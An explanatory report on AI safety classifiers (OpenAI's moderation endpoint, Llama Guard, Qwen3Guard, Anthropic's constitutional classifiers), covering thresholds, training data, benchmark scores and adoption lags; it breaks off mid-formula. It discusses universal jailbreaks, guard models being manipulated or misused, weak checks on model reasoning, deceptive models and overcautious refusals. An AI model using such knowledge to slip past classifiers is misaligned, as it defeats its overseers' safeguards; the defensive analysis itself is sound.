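# Safety classifiers for AI models and their rapid path from research to deployment

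## What safety classifiers do and how adoption speed is measured

A safety classifier is an AI model that scores text for a defined kind of harm, such as help with building a biological weapon. It checks the text going into or coming out of the guarded model, which is the AI model that answers the user. When the score is high enough, the surrounding system withholds the answer or sends the request elsewhere. Developers use three main kinds of safety classifier. Moderation filters sort text into broad categories such as hate or sexual content. Guard models are language models that a developer releases, usually as a download, for others to use as safety classifiers. Constitutional classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Safety classifiers went from published research to standard use within months, while much other AI safety research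 took years to reach a product or is still unused.

### One request, step by step

According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page from the AI company Anthropic, automated checks run on every request to its model Claude Fable 5.2. They cover everything the model reads: the typed question, attached files, memory of earlier conversations, web search results and content from connected services. If a student attaches a toxicology paper and asks how one of the toxins acts on cells, a sentence in the paper can therefore trigger a block, even though the student didn't write it.

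An input classifier scores this material before the guarded model writes anything. If the score is low, the guarded model starts to answer and a second check begins. Language models produce text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and chat products show them as they come, so checking only the finished answer would make the student wait for all of it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier, built at Anthropic, that estimates at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system stops the answer there and cannot reverse that decision.

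Some answers look harmful only when read with the question that prompted them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which scores the answer a batch of tokens at a time, together with the conversation before it. The paper also uses linear probes, very small classifiers that take the guarded model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while writing) as input instead of its text.

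If no check flags the request, the student gets the answer. If one does, Anthropic's own apps usually fall back to a less capable model. A flagged toxicology question goes to Claude Opus 5, which answers in the same conversation under a notice that the model has switched. Opus has its own safeguards, so the request can fail again. The system blocks some requests without a fallback, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Companies that build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request ends with a stop notice.

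Developers can also train the guarded model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of good refusals or rewarding it for answers that human raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this "behavioral alignment" and lists classifiers separately under "detection and intervention". It reports that current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, and that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the safety training. Safety training can also overcorrect, leading a model to decline ordinary medical questions.

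A developer can retrain, tighten or switch off a classifier that reads only text without changing the model it guards. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it released one underlying model under two names: Fable 5 for everyone, with the classifiers on, and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. According to Anthropic's billing guide, software that calls the model receives a "refusal" both for a classifier block and for the model's own decision to decline, but a further field identifies the classifier that acted.

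Developers generally use both. Sharma and colleagues compare the arrangement to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, and developers hope the holes do not line up.

### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

For a text *x*, a classifier computes a score *s(x)*, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that *x* is harmful. The developer picks a threshold *t* based on how much risk to accept, and the system acts when *s(x)* > *t*. Some products provide both scores and yes-or-no decisions. For example, the moderation model that OpenAI offers to other companies returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). In its guide for programmers, *Moderation*, OpenAI recommends using the overall flag for a first decision and the scores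 for finer work, such as choosing which cases a human should review.

Every check ends in one of four ways:

| | Score above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful text** | Correct block | Missed harm |
| **Harmless text** | False positive | Correct delivery |

Lowering the threshold moves cases from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, so the system catches more harm but also blocks more harmless requests. To improve one row without worsening the other, the developer needs a classifier that is better at separating harmful from harmless text.

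Developers often start by deciding how many refusals they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set their thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and then compared how well the systems resisted human attackers. The comparison would mean little without a common refusal rate, because any classifier can look strong if it blocks enough.

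When harmful requests are rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. In a hypothetical set of one million requests, 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 95 correct flags and about 1,000 false positives. Its recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, is 95%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only about 9% because harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones.

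Whether a flag counts as an error also depends on what the developer intends the classifier to flag, so false-positive rates from two developers may not measure the same thing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a flag on "out-of-scope" content, and the scope includes dual-use work, which can serve good or harmful ends. By this definition, the classifier worked correctly if a vaccine researcher's harmless virology question goes to a weaker model. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin, a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very probably harmless. At launch, the margin covered almost all of biology. The company narrowed it in August 2026 by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, so adjusting a threshold is not the only way to change what gets blocked.

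### What the safeguards are for

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. They reason that an untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs many detailed answers and cannot tell a wrong one from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little help. The weapons that most concern developers are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN).

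All of this is misuse, meaning harm that a user seeks with the model's help. Misalignment is harm that comes from the model's own unwanted aims or conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines it as an AI's tendency to act against what people intend or value, whether those people are developers, users or society as a whole. Classifiers can monitor for either, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but a classifier trained to spot questions about toxins will not detect a model that deceives its operator.

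A model has open weights when anyone can download the numbers it learned in training and run a copy. Whoever runs the copy decides whether to run a classifier beside it. Clifford points out in *Preventing AI Misuse*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that removing a filter from a downloaded model can be as simple as changing a few lines of code. Open weights are an advantage for guard models, because any company can download one and put it in front of its own product.

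A safety framework is a developer's published commitment to add specified safeguards when its models reach specified levels of dangerous capability. The developer tests whether a model has reached such a level. If it has, the developer adds the safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead with training or release.

### Three dates

Medical researchers have argued for years about how long a discovery takes to reach patients. A popular figure is 17 years. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) traced this figure to three estimates that measured different parts of the process. One measured the time from original research to use in practice, and another the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. Few of the 23 papers on time lags included in the review were comparable.

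The remedy is to fix the events first and subtract afterwards. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, settled on eleven datable events, including the main publication, the first use in patients outside research, and the point at which a treatment becomes standard practice. Those three carry over to AI safety techniques fairly directly:

- First publication (*P*) is the day a paper or report describing the technique becomes public.
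- First production use (*U*) is the day the technique first affects what real users receive.
- Use by default (*D*) is the day from which a provider applies the technique to all of a product's traffic unless somebody turns it off.

The adoption lag is either *U* − *P* or *D* − *P*, and a claim about speed is hard to assess without knowing which was used. Default use is a kind of production use, so *D* never comes before *U*, but *P* can come before or after either date.

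Some cases are hard to categorize. Before any production use, Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifier in "shadow deployment", where it scored real traffic without acting on the scores. This counts as testing because it didn't change what users received. OpenAI's moderation model is free, but the company building an application has to request the scores and decide what to do with them, so it counts as production use (*U*) where a company does this, but not as default use (*D*). *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of safeguards that operate while a model runs, makes the same distinction by listing Anthropic's classifiers as running on the provider's own servers and OpenAI's advice to use the moderation model as not enforced by the platform. Parts of a single product can also differ. Anthropic's checks on Fable run by default everywhere, while the fallback is on by default in the apps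 but not in the API.

First use can also be hard to date, because a company may add a safeguard without announcing it. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had been running classifiers on its models "for some time", which is too vague to calculate a lag from.

### Why a lag can be zero or negative

A company that learns of a technique from someone else's paper can only adopt it after the paper appears, so the lag between publication and adoption is always positive. A developer that does its own research can put a technique into its product while its researchers are still writing the paper. If the paper is to report results from real traffic, the technique must have some contact with the product before publication. The developer also chooses when to publish.

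OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which are not classifiers, illustrate how adoption speed is measured. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, dated 27 January 2022, presented the models, which were trained on human ratings of their answers, and made them the default on OpenAI's API. Counted from that announcement, the lag to default use is zero. The lag to first production use is about minus twelve months, because an earlier version had been in use since January 2021. OpenAI left the exact training method of the deployed models to a "forthcoming publication", so that method was in default use before the paper describing it came out.

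Yet the core technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, dates to a 2017 paper that OpenAI cites among its own earlier work. Counted from that paper, first production use took three to four years. Both figures are correct, but one measures the adoption of the technique in general and the other the adoption of one version of it, so someone could choose between them to make OpenAI look fast or slow. The same confusion can arise with classifiers because filters for harmful text are much older than constitutional classifiers, so each kind needs its own set of dates.

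Medicine has these overlaps too. For the antipsychotic drug olanzapine, the paper on the second phase of human trials appeared after the third phase had started. Hanney and colleagues therefore count a stage as finished when the next one begins, whatever the publication date. They count a study of aneurysm screening that began in 1984 and reported in 1991 as lasting five years, because the follow-up trial started in 1989.

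When the company that publishes a technique is also the one using it, a lag near zero is weak evidence of how fast research spreads. A better measure is how long a second company, which had to learn of the work from outside, took to adopt it. Fast adoption also doesn't show that a technique works. Morris and colleagues cite lidocaine, which doctors widely gave for 25 years as a preventive treatment after heart attacks, with no evidence that it was effective.

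### Three accounts of the speed

Three compatible explanations could account for why the lag for safety classifiers looks so short. First, developers may have moved quickly because they wanted to release models they themselves considered dangerous, and because they faced government pressure and had made their own commitments to add safeguards. If so, adoption dates should cluster around risky releases, new commitments and legal deadlines, and uptake should be slow where there was no such pressure. Second, classifiers may have spread because a developer can add one to a finished model, test it separately and adjust it later. In that case, other techniques with those features should spread about as fast, and techniques without them should lag even under the same pressure. Third, adoption may be shallow, with much of the apparent speed coming from counting first uses and announcements. A closer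 look should then find few developers using classifiers, narrow areas of harm covered, optional tools that many applications leave off, and a much longer lag to default use than to first production use.

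## From moderation filters to open guard models

Newspapers and online platforms used machine learning to filter readers' comments years before chatbots needed filtering. In 2017, Google released Perspective API, an online service built by its Counter Abuse Technology team and Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on social problems. The service scores a comment for toxicity, roughly the chance that its rudeness would make other people leave the discussion, and for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on someone's identity. In June 2017, The New York Times announced that the tool would let it open most of its articles to comments by the end of the year. By 2021, Jigsaw was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop.

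Researchers soon applied the tool to language models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) sorted 223 research papers by how they used the tool. In 29, researchers removed toxic text from a language model's training data. In another 61, they used the scores to test language models, mostly by labelling what the models wrote. The service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI has advanced and fewer customers now want a standalone tool for this job.

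### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

On 10 August 2022, OpenAI opened a new moderation endpoint, a web address where programs can send text and get scores back. It was free for checking content generated through OpenAI's own API, but OpenAI did not yet support using it on other companies' traffic. OpenAI released a technical paper and a test dataset with the launch post, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022).

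OpenAI had a content filtering product before it published the paper. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI improves its AI-powered content filter and makes it free to use* (2022) described the launch as a major update to an existing tool. The adoption lag is therefore about zero for the version in the paper and negative for OpenAI's filtering as a whole.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a moderation filter that covers five broad categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The filter also gives separate scores for three severe subcategories, which are sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence. The category definitions also list what the filter should let through, such as sex education or a hateful statement quoted in order to comment on it. The filter is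 a small GPT model with its output layer replaced by eight small networks, one for each score.

Most of the paper is about getting good training examples, which are scarce. Only 0.017% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled contained hateful threats. At that rate, labellers would have to read nearly 600,000 random prompts to find 100 examples. OpenAI instead used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next:

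1. OpenAI takes a large random sample of its traffic, masks personal details and scores the text with its latest moderation model.
2. It picks some samples at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model is least certain.
3. People label the chosen samples, and OpenAI retrains the model on the enlarged dataset and repeats the process.

To test active learning, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled examples and ran three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 new samples from 500,000. About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning contained undesired content, against 3.4% of those chosen at random. Active learning found 22 times as many hateful threats as random sampling.

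Almost all traffic is harmless, so a careless labeller who marked everything safe would agree with an expert more than 96% of the time. To check the labels, the auditors therefore measured agreement on ten samples per category that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the model scored as likely to be undesired. The team also trained models on one half of the data and used them to look for mistakes in the other half. When more than 30% of an audited batch of suspicious labels were wrong, people relabelled all the suspicious ones.

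The team filled some gaps with text written by GPT-3 and examples built from templates. An early version of the filter had rated the bare phrase "black women." as hateful. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples reduced this bias and improved the filter's detection of hate, but adding a large amount of uncurated synthetic text made the filter worse. Constitutional classifiers, which came later, rely far more on synthetic examples.

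The paper measures performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which combines precision and recall across all thresholds into one number, where 1 is perfect. On hateful content in OpenAI's own test set, the new filter scored 0.80 and Perspective 0.69. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the scores were 0.91 and 0.88. Perspective scored higher on Jigsaw's collection of toxic comments, 0.98 to 0.93. Each filter outscored the other on data labelled by its own maker's rules, and a company whose rules differ from both should expect worse performance from either. English made up about 95% of the training data, and OpenAI had not tested the filter rigorously in other languages.

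### Why comment filters missed harmful prompts

People mostly state their views outright on social media, but they ask chatbots questions and give them instructions, so a harmful request can be polite. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this difference mattered, using a random sample of prompts that people had typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023.

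Four researchers labelled the prompts as toxic or not toxic, and agreed on 96% of a trial batch of 720. To save work, they set aside the prompts with the lowest Perspective scores as harmless. In the trial, this shortcut had missed one of the 48 toxic prompts. The finished dataset has 10,166 prompts, of which 7.1% are toxic. Labels also identify jailbreak attempts, 1.75% of the total, in which the user tries to trick the chatbot into giving a toxic answer by using harmless-looking text.

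Lin and colleagues ran the OpenAI and Perspective filters at their makers' suggested thresholds. They also trained copies of RoBERTa, a small language model, on different data and tested them on the same prompts:

| Filter | Precision | Recall | Share of jailbreak attempts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Perspective API | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| RoBERTa trained on six older toxicity datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 5.1% |
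| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

The two commercial filters were usually right when they flagged a prompt, but they missed about 90% or more of the toxic prompts. The scoring covered only prompts that people had labelled, which may have made Perspective look better than it was, because toxic prompts it had wrongly set aside did not count against it. RoBERTa did much better when trained on chatbot prompts than when trained on the older datasets, so the kind of training text made a large difference.

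In ToxicChat, RoBERTa judged prompts hardly any better when it was also given the chatbot's answer. This is weak evidence against the exchange classifiers Anthropic later built, because those judge the answer.

OpenAI has since replaced the filter in this test with a model based on GPT-4o, launched in September 2024, that also accepts images. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the company calibrated the new scores so that each should match the actual likelihood that text belongs in a category. OpenAI also reports that the update improved accuracy across forty languages. Developers can now request moderation scores in the same call that generates an answer, according to OpenAI's current guide.

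### Llama Guard

Meta responded to these shortcomings by using a language model as the filter. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 13 December 2023) lists four problems with existing moderation services. The services did not distinguish between users' requests and an AI's answers, and each enforced a fixed set of rules. Customers could not retrain them because they were available only through an API. They also used small models.

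Llama Guard is a version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight language model, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A single check works like this:

1. The developer's software writes an instruction asking whether the user's messages, or the AI's, contain unsafe content.
2. Below it comes a numbered list of harms, with a plain description of what is and is not acceptable under each.
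3. The conversation follows.
4. The last part specifies the format of the reply.
5. Llama Guard replies "safe" or "unsafe". If the reply is "unsafe", a second line gives the numbers of the harms involved.

The probability the model assigns to the first word serves as the score, so a developer can still choose a threshold. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard checks both messages, with only the wording of the instruction changed. It rates the question safe and the answer unsafe, and it labels the answer with the category number for criminal planning.

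The original list has six harms: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. For training data, the researchers took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write both helpful answers and refusals. Meta's red team, staff whose job is to provoke bad behaviour from AI models, then labelled every prompt and answer.

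That produced 13,997 labelled pairs. The researchers trained on about 10,500 of them and kept the rest for testing. Training took 500 steps on one machine with eight graphics processors. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about self-harm.

A model trained on one list of harms could memorise it. To prevent this, the researchers shuffled the numbering and removed harms from the list at random. In some examples they removed every harm that the text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". This taught Llama Guard to judge a conversation by the list it was given.

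A developer can therefore change the rules by editing text. A pharmacy whose chatbot has to discuss opioids could delete the entry on controlled substances, or rewrite it to allow questions about prescribed doses but not requests to obtain the drugs illegally. The pharmacy could also add two to four example conversations under each entry. If that is not enough, it can train the model further on its own data. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the training examples to match an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of them.

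The results in the paper, again as AUPRC, were:

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI endpoint | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's own test set is weak evidence that it is the better filter, because the other filters had no category for some of the harms in that set. For instance, OpenAI's endpoint scored 0.035 on prompts about illegal weapons. Llama Guard's result on OpenAI's test set is more impressive, because it had not trained on that data. It came close to OpenAI's filter when its prompt included only OpenAI's categories, and overtook it, scoring 0.872, when the prompt also included examples.

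On ToxicChat, the gap in AUPRC between Llama Guard and the older filters is also much smaller than the older filters' very low recall would suggest. Lin and colleagues measured recall at the recommended thresholds, while AUPRC covers every threshold. The older filters could often rank a harmful prompt above a harmless one, but their recommended thresholds were much too high for chatbot prompts.

Inan and colleagues also listed weaknesses in their filter. Its training labels were all in English. Text in the conversation might manipulate it, because it is itself a language model that follows instructions. Someone who used it as a chatbot could also get it to produce unsafe text.

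Microsoft was already offering a comparable cloud service, Azure AI Content Safety, which rates text or images from 0 to 6 for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Inan and colleagues used it as a point of comparison, so it was available by December 2023 at the latest. Like OpenAI's endpoint, it was optional, so its availability does not show when such filters were used by default.

Meta released Llama Guard's weights with the paper, but the release doesn't show how many deployments of open models run a guard model. The claim that adoption was fast depends heavily on that number.

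### Guard models after Llama Guard

Other developers picked up the idea within about a year. In 2024, Google published ShieldGemma, in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the Allen Institute for AI published WildGuard, which also judges whether an answer is a refusal. IBM's Granite Guardian added checks for AI systems that look up documents, such as whether the documents support the answer. These releases are good evidence that the idea spread quickly beyond Meta, but a research team can publish a guard model without having a product.

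Meta also continued to update Llama Guard. Llama Guard 2 was built on a newer model with 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 supports more languages and comes in a version with only 1 billion parameters. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and can process images as well as text.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a guard model with a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, because companies disagree about borderline content. Earlier open guard models could check an answer only once it was complete, so Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version that checks each token as the guarded model writes it. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, and its developers trained it on more than 1.19 million examples.

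To find controversial cases for Qwen3Guard, its developers split the training data in two. On each half, they trained one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones, so that one was more permissive than the other. They then ran both models on the other half and labeled cases controversial when the two disagreed. A company using Qwen3Guard can treat these cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), which is roughly like choosing a threshold.

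The choice of mode makes a big difference to F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are high only when both are high. On ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another test of prompts, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

The report's headline average for English prompts, 90.0, is calculated from the better mode's score on each test. A company has to pick one mode before it knows what its users will type. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the report's 87.0 for PolyGuard, an earlier guard model.

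Instead of an editable list of harms, developers give OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy at run time, and the model reasons about whether content breaks it. It grew out of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI was already using internally, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. OpenAI trained it by rewarding judgments that applied a policy consistently. The company can change its rules in production faster by changing the written policy than by retraining a classifier, and it often launches new models under stricter policies. However, reasoning takes more time and computing power than an ordinary check. As with the 2022 endpoint, an internal version preceded the public release.

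Newer guard models check more than single prompts and answers. *UniGuard* (2026) compares several of them, including AgentDoG, which checks for risks across all the steps an AI agent takes, such as its use of tools. PolicyGuard and DynaGuard check for violations of a stated policy. *SafePyramid* (2026) benchmarks guards that receive their policy in the prompt.

*PGuard* (November 2026) uses signals from inside the guarded model, as linear probes do, whereas a guard like Qwen3Guard runs a separate model over the text. This makes PGuard less portable, because a company that reaches a model only through an API can put a separate guard in front of it but cannot read the internal state PGuard needs.

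### OpenAI's image classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects possible images of child sexual abuse (OpenAI, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). Platforms have long compared uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but that method cannot recognise new ones. OpenAI's classifier estimates whether a new image is abusive and separately signals whether AI may have made it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit that receives reports of such material, helped train and evaluate the classifier.

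OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be roughly twice as likely to be correct. The company fal, one of the outside testers, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material.

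Organisations can use the classifier for free, but they have to apply. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), applicants need a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how a model works and how well it performs, on the same day. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, found a serious racial gap in the classifier's detection rates. It caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images resemble real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless praised OpenAI for publishing the figures. Other developers of such classifiers release no model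 cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether their products do better.

### How current guard models compare

Developers usually test a guard model against its rivals and report that it performs best. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, tested 18 guard models from other developers. It has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and the harmful ones cover nine kinds of risk and ten styles of attack. Four AI models answered the prompts, writing out their reasoning first. Three other AI models labelled each piece of text safe or unsafe by majority vote.

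F1 scores for a selection of the guards were:

| Guard model | Parameters | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 7 billion | 39.9 | 24.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion | 70.5 | 63.7 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
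| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 85.5 | 71.8 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

(TRACE lists a 20-billion-parameter model as "GPTSafeGuard", which appears to be gpt-oss-safeguard.)

Newer and larger models did not always score higher. Llama Guard 4 scored below Llama Guard 3 in all three columns, and well below the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has a twentieth of its parameters. Llama Guard 4's weaker performance in Chinese explains only part of this, since it reached only 69.1 on prompts in English.

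Fourteen of the 18 guards did best on prompts, and reasoning was generally the hardest text to judge. This weakness matters for products that show users the model's reasoning, because a model can write out dangerous details there and then refuse in its final answer. The guards were also very poor at identifying the passage that made a text unsafe, which a human reviewer would want to see.

TRACE also has limits. Its labels come from AI models, one of them made by the company behind Qwen3Guard. Its harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets, so a guard could raise its score by recognising each dataset's style.

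F1 scores can also hide how often a guard blocks harmless text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a rival guard model, found that Llama Guard 3 and 4 lagged in its general comparison but passed 94.8% and 93.2% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. A company that most wants to avoid false positives could reasonably prefer them to guards with higher F1 scores.

*Semalith v1.4* (2026), another comparison by a competitor, found the opposite problem in Granite Guardian 3.3. The model led on tests of clearly harmful requests but flagged 54.9% of 532 harmless examples. Semalith itself flagged 47.4% of them, so this set may be unusually difficult.

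A harder problem is how well guards handle prompts unlike those in public datasets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models. Two sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying the prompt, a weakness that Inan and colleagues had warned about in Llama Guard.

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was right 85.3% of the time on the full test set but only 33.8% of the time on new prompts that did not come from public datasets. It may have learned patterns common in well-known benchmarks, or been trained on some of their questions. TRACE also takes its prompts from public datasets, so its scores could be too high for the same reason.

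## Constitutional classifiers: how they are trained and how they were tested

Guard models can do much worse on unfamiliar prompts, so anyone trying to extract weapons information from a chatbot has good reason to look for such prompts. Anthropic designed constitutional classifiers to resist these attempts. The first ones covered only CBRN weapons, a far narrower range of harms than guard models cover, and Anthropic tested them largely by paying people to try to break them.

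### The three aims

Sharma and colleagues introduced constitutional classifiers in January 2025. The first of their three aims was to resist universal jailbreaks, even if some harmful answers still got through.

The second aim was to make the classifiers practical to deploy. They had to be affordable to run, flag few harmless requests and let answers appear on screen as the guarded model generated them. The third was to make them easy to adapt, so that Anthropic could cover a new kind of harm or respond to a new jailbreak by editing the rules and generating new data.

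The first two aims conflict, and the first version leaned so heavily towards resistance that it refused a great many ordinary requests.

### From written rules to training data

Anthropic calls the written rules a constitution, and the paper includes one for chemical weapons. Its rules on harmful content cover obtaining, producing and weaponising the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly, and getting around restrictions on their sale.

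The list of harmless topics is much longer. Some are ordinary chemistry, such as how soap is made or how to work safely in a laboratory, and some have nothing to do with chemistry, such as making a sandwich. The rest are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons, such as phishing or counterfeiting money. They count as harmless here because this classifier is meant to catch only harmful requests about chemical weapons.

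Anthropic turns the rules into training data in several steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has learned to be useful but not to refuse, writes requests covering the categories in the constitution. It then writes harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another language model removes refusals, which even a helpful-only model sometimes produces.
3. Data augmentation multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the instructions around them and applying known jailbreaks. The meaning stays the same, so each new version keeps its label.
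4. In automated red teaming, the helpful-only model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones, which become further training examples.
5. The developers add a pool of harmless text from outside contractors to reduce false positives.

A rule that permits questions about soap might yield a student's question and an answer, plus French and paraphrased versions of both, all labelled "harmless". Nobody has to label these examples by hand, whereas OpenAI's 2022 moderation filter depended on people labelling real traffic.

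Sharma and colleagues used training data from automated red teaming for the first version but left it out of the second, because the examples meant to be harmless were too close to the forbidden categories and blurred the boundary.

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples from the harmless rules, keeping the contractors' harmless text in both cases. Including the examples improved resistance to jailbreaks by more than 40%, probably because of the threshold. If a classifier gives high scores to questions about both soap and nerve agents, the developer has to raise the threshold to let the soap questions through, and some of the nerve agent questions then pass too.

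*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open-weight constitutional classifier, similarly argues that a list of harm categories can be used to label data but doesn't specify where the boundary between harmful and harmless content lies. HaloGuard's constitution therefore pairs each forbidden behaviour with legitimate contexts to preserve, such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion. Its developers use these contexts to generate harmless examples that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones.

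### The input and output classifiers

Anthropic's developers made both classifiers by further training language models on the synthetic data. The best starting point was a base model, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training. Safety-trained models did worse, probably because they had already learned a broader idea of harm than the constitution's. For example, such a model might treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous, while the constitution allows some.

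The input classifier works much like Llama Guard, except that its instruction ends mid-sentence. The model then predicts whether the sentence should continue by describing the conversation as harmful.

The output classifier scores every token using a "value head", a small extra layer that turns the classifier's internal state at each token into a number. Classifiers that gave their verdict by completing a sentence were more accurate in tests, but Sharma and colleagues chose the value head because it made it simpler to show answers as the guarded model writes them.

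Training adjusts the output classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For an answer of *n* tokens, the loss is:

*L* = *λ* · NTP + BCE(*y*, *p*₁) + BCE(*y*, *p*₂) + … + BCE(*y*, *p*ₙ)

The terms are:

- *y* is the correct label, 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless.
- *p*ₖ is the classifier's estimate, after the first *k* tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful.
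- BCE is binary cross-entropy, the penalty for a wrong estimate. It equals −log *p*ₖ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*ₖ) for a harmless one. If the answer is harmful, an estimate of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and an estimate of 0.1 costs about 2.3.
- NTP is the next-token prediction loss, the usual penalty in language-model training for predicting the next piece of text badly. It acts as a brake on overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere.
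- *λ* sets how much the NTP term counts.

Because the penalty applies at every token, the classifier lowers its loss by recognising a harmful answer early. The loss should also reflect that a single score above the threshold ends the answer for good. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a harmless answer gets scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 at three successive tokens. The system stops the answer at the second token, so the user never sees the third, even though its score is below the threshold.

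Sharma and colleagues therefore blend two ways of calculating *p*ₖ:

*p*ₖ = (1 − *ω*) · *s*ₖ + *ω* · max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ)

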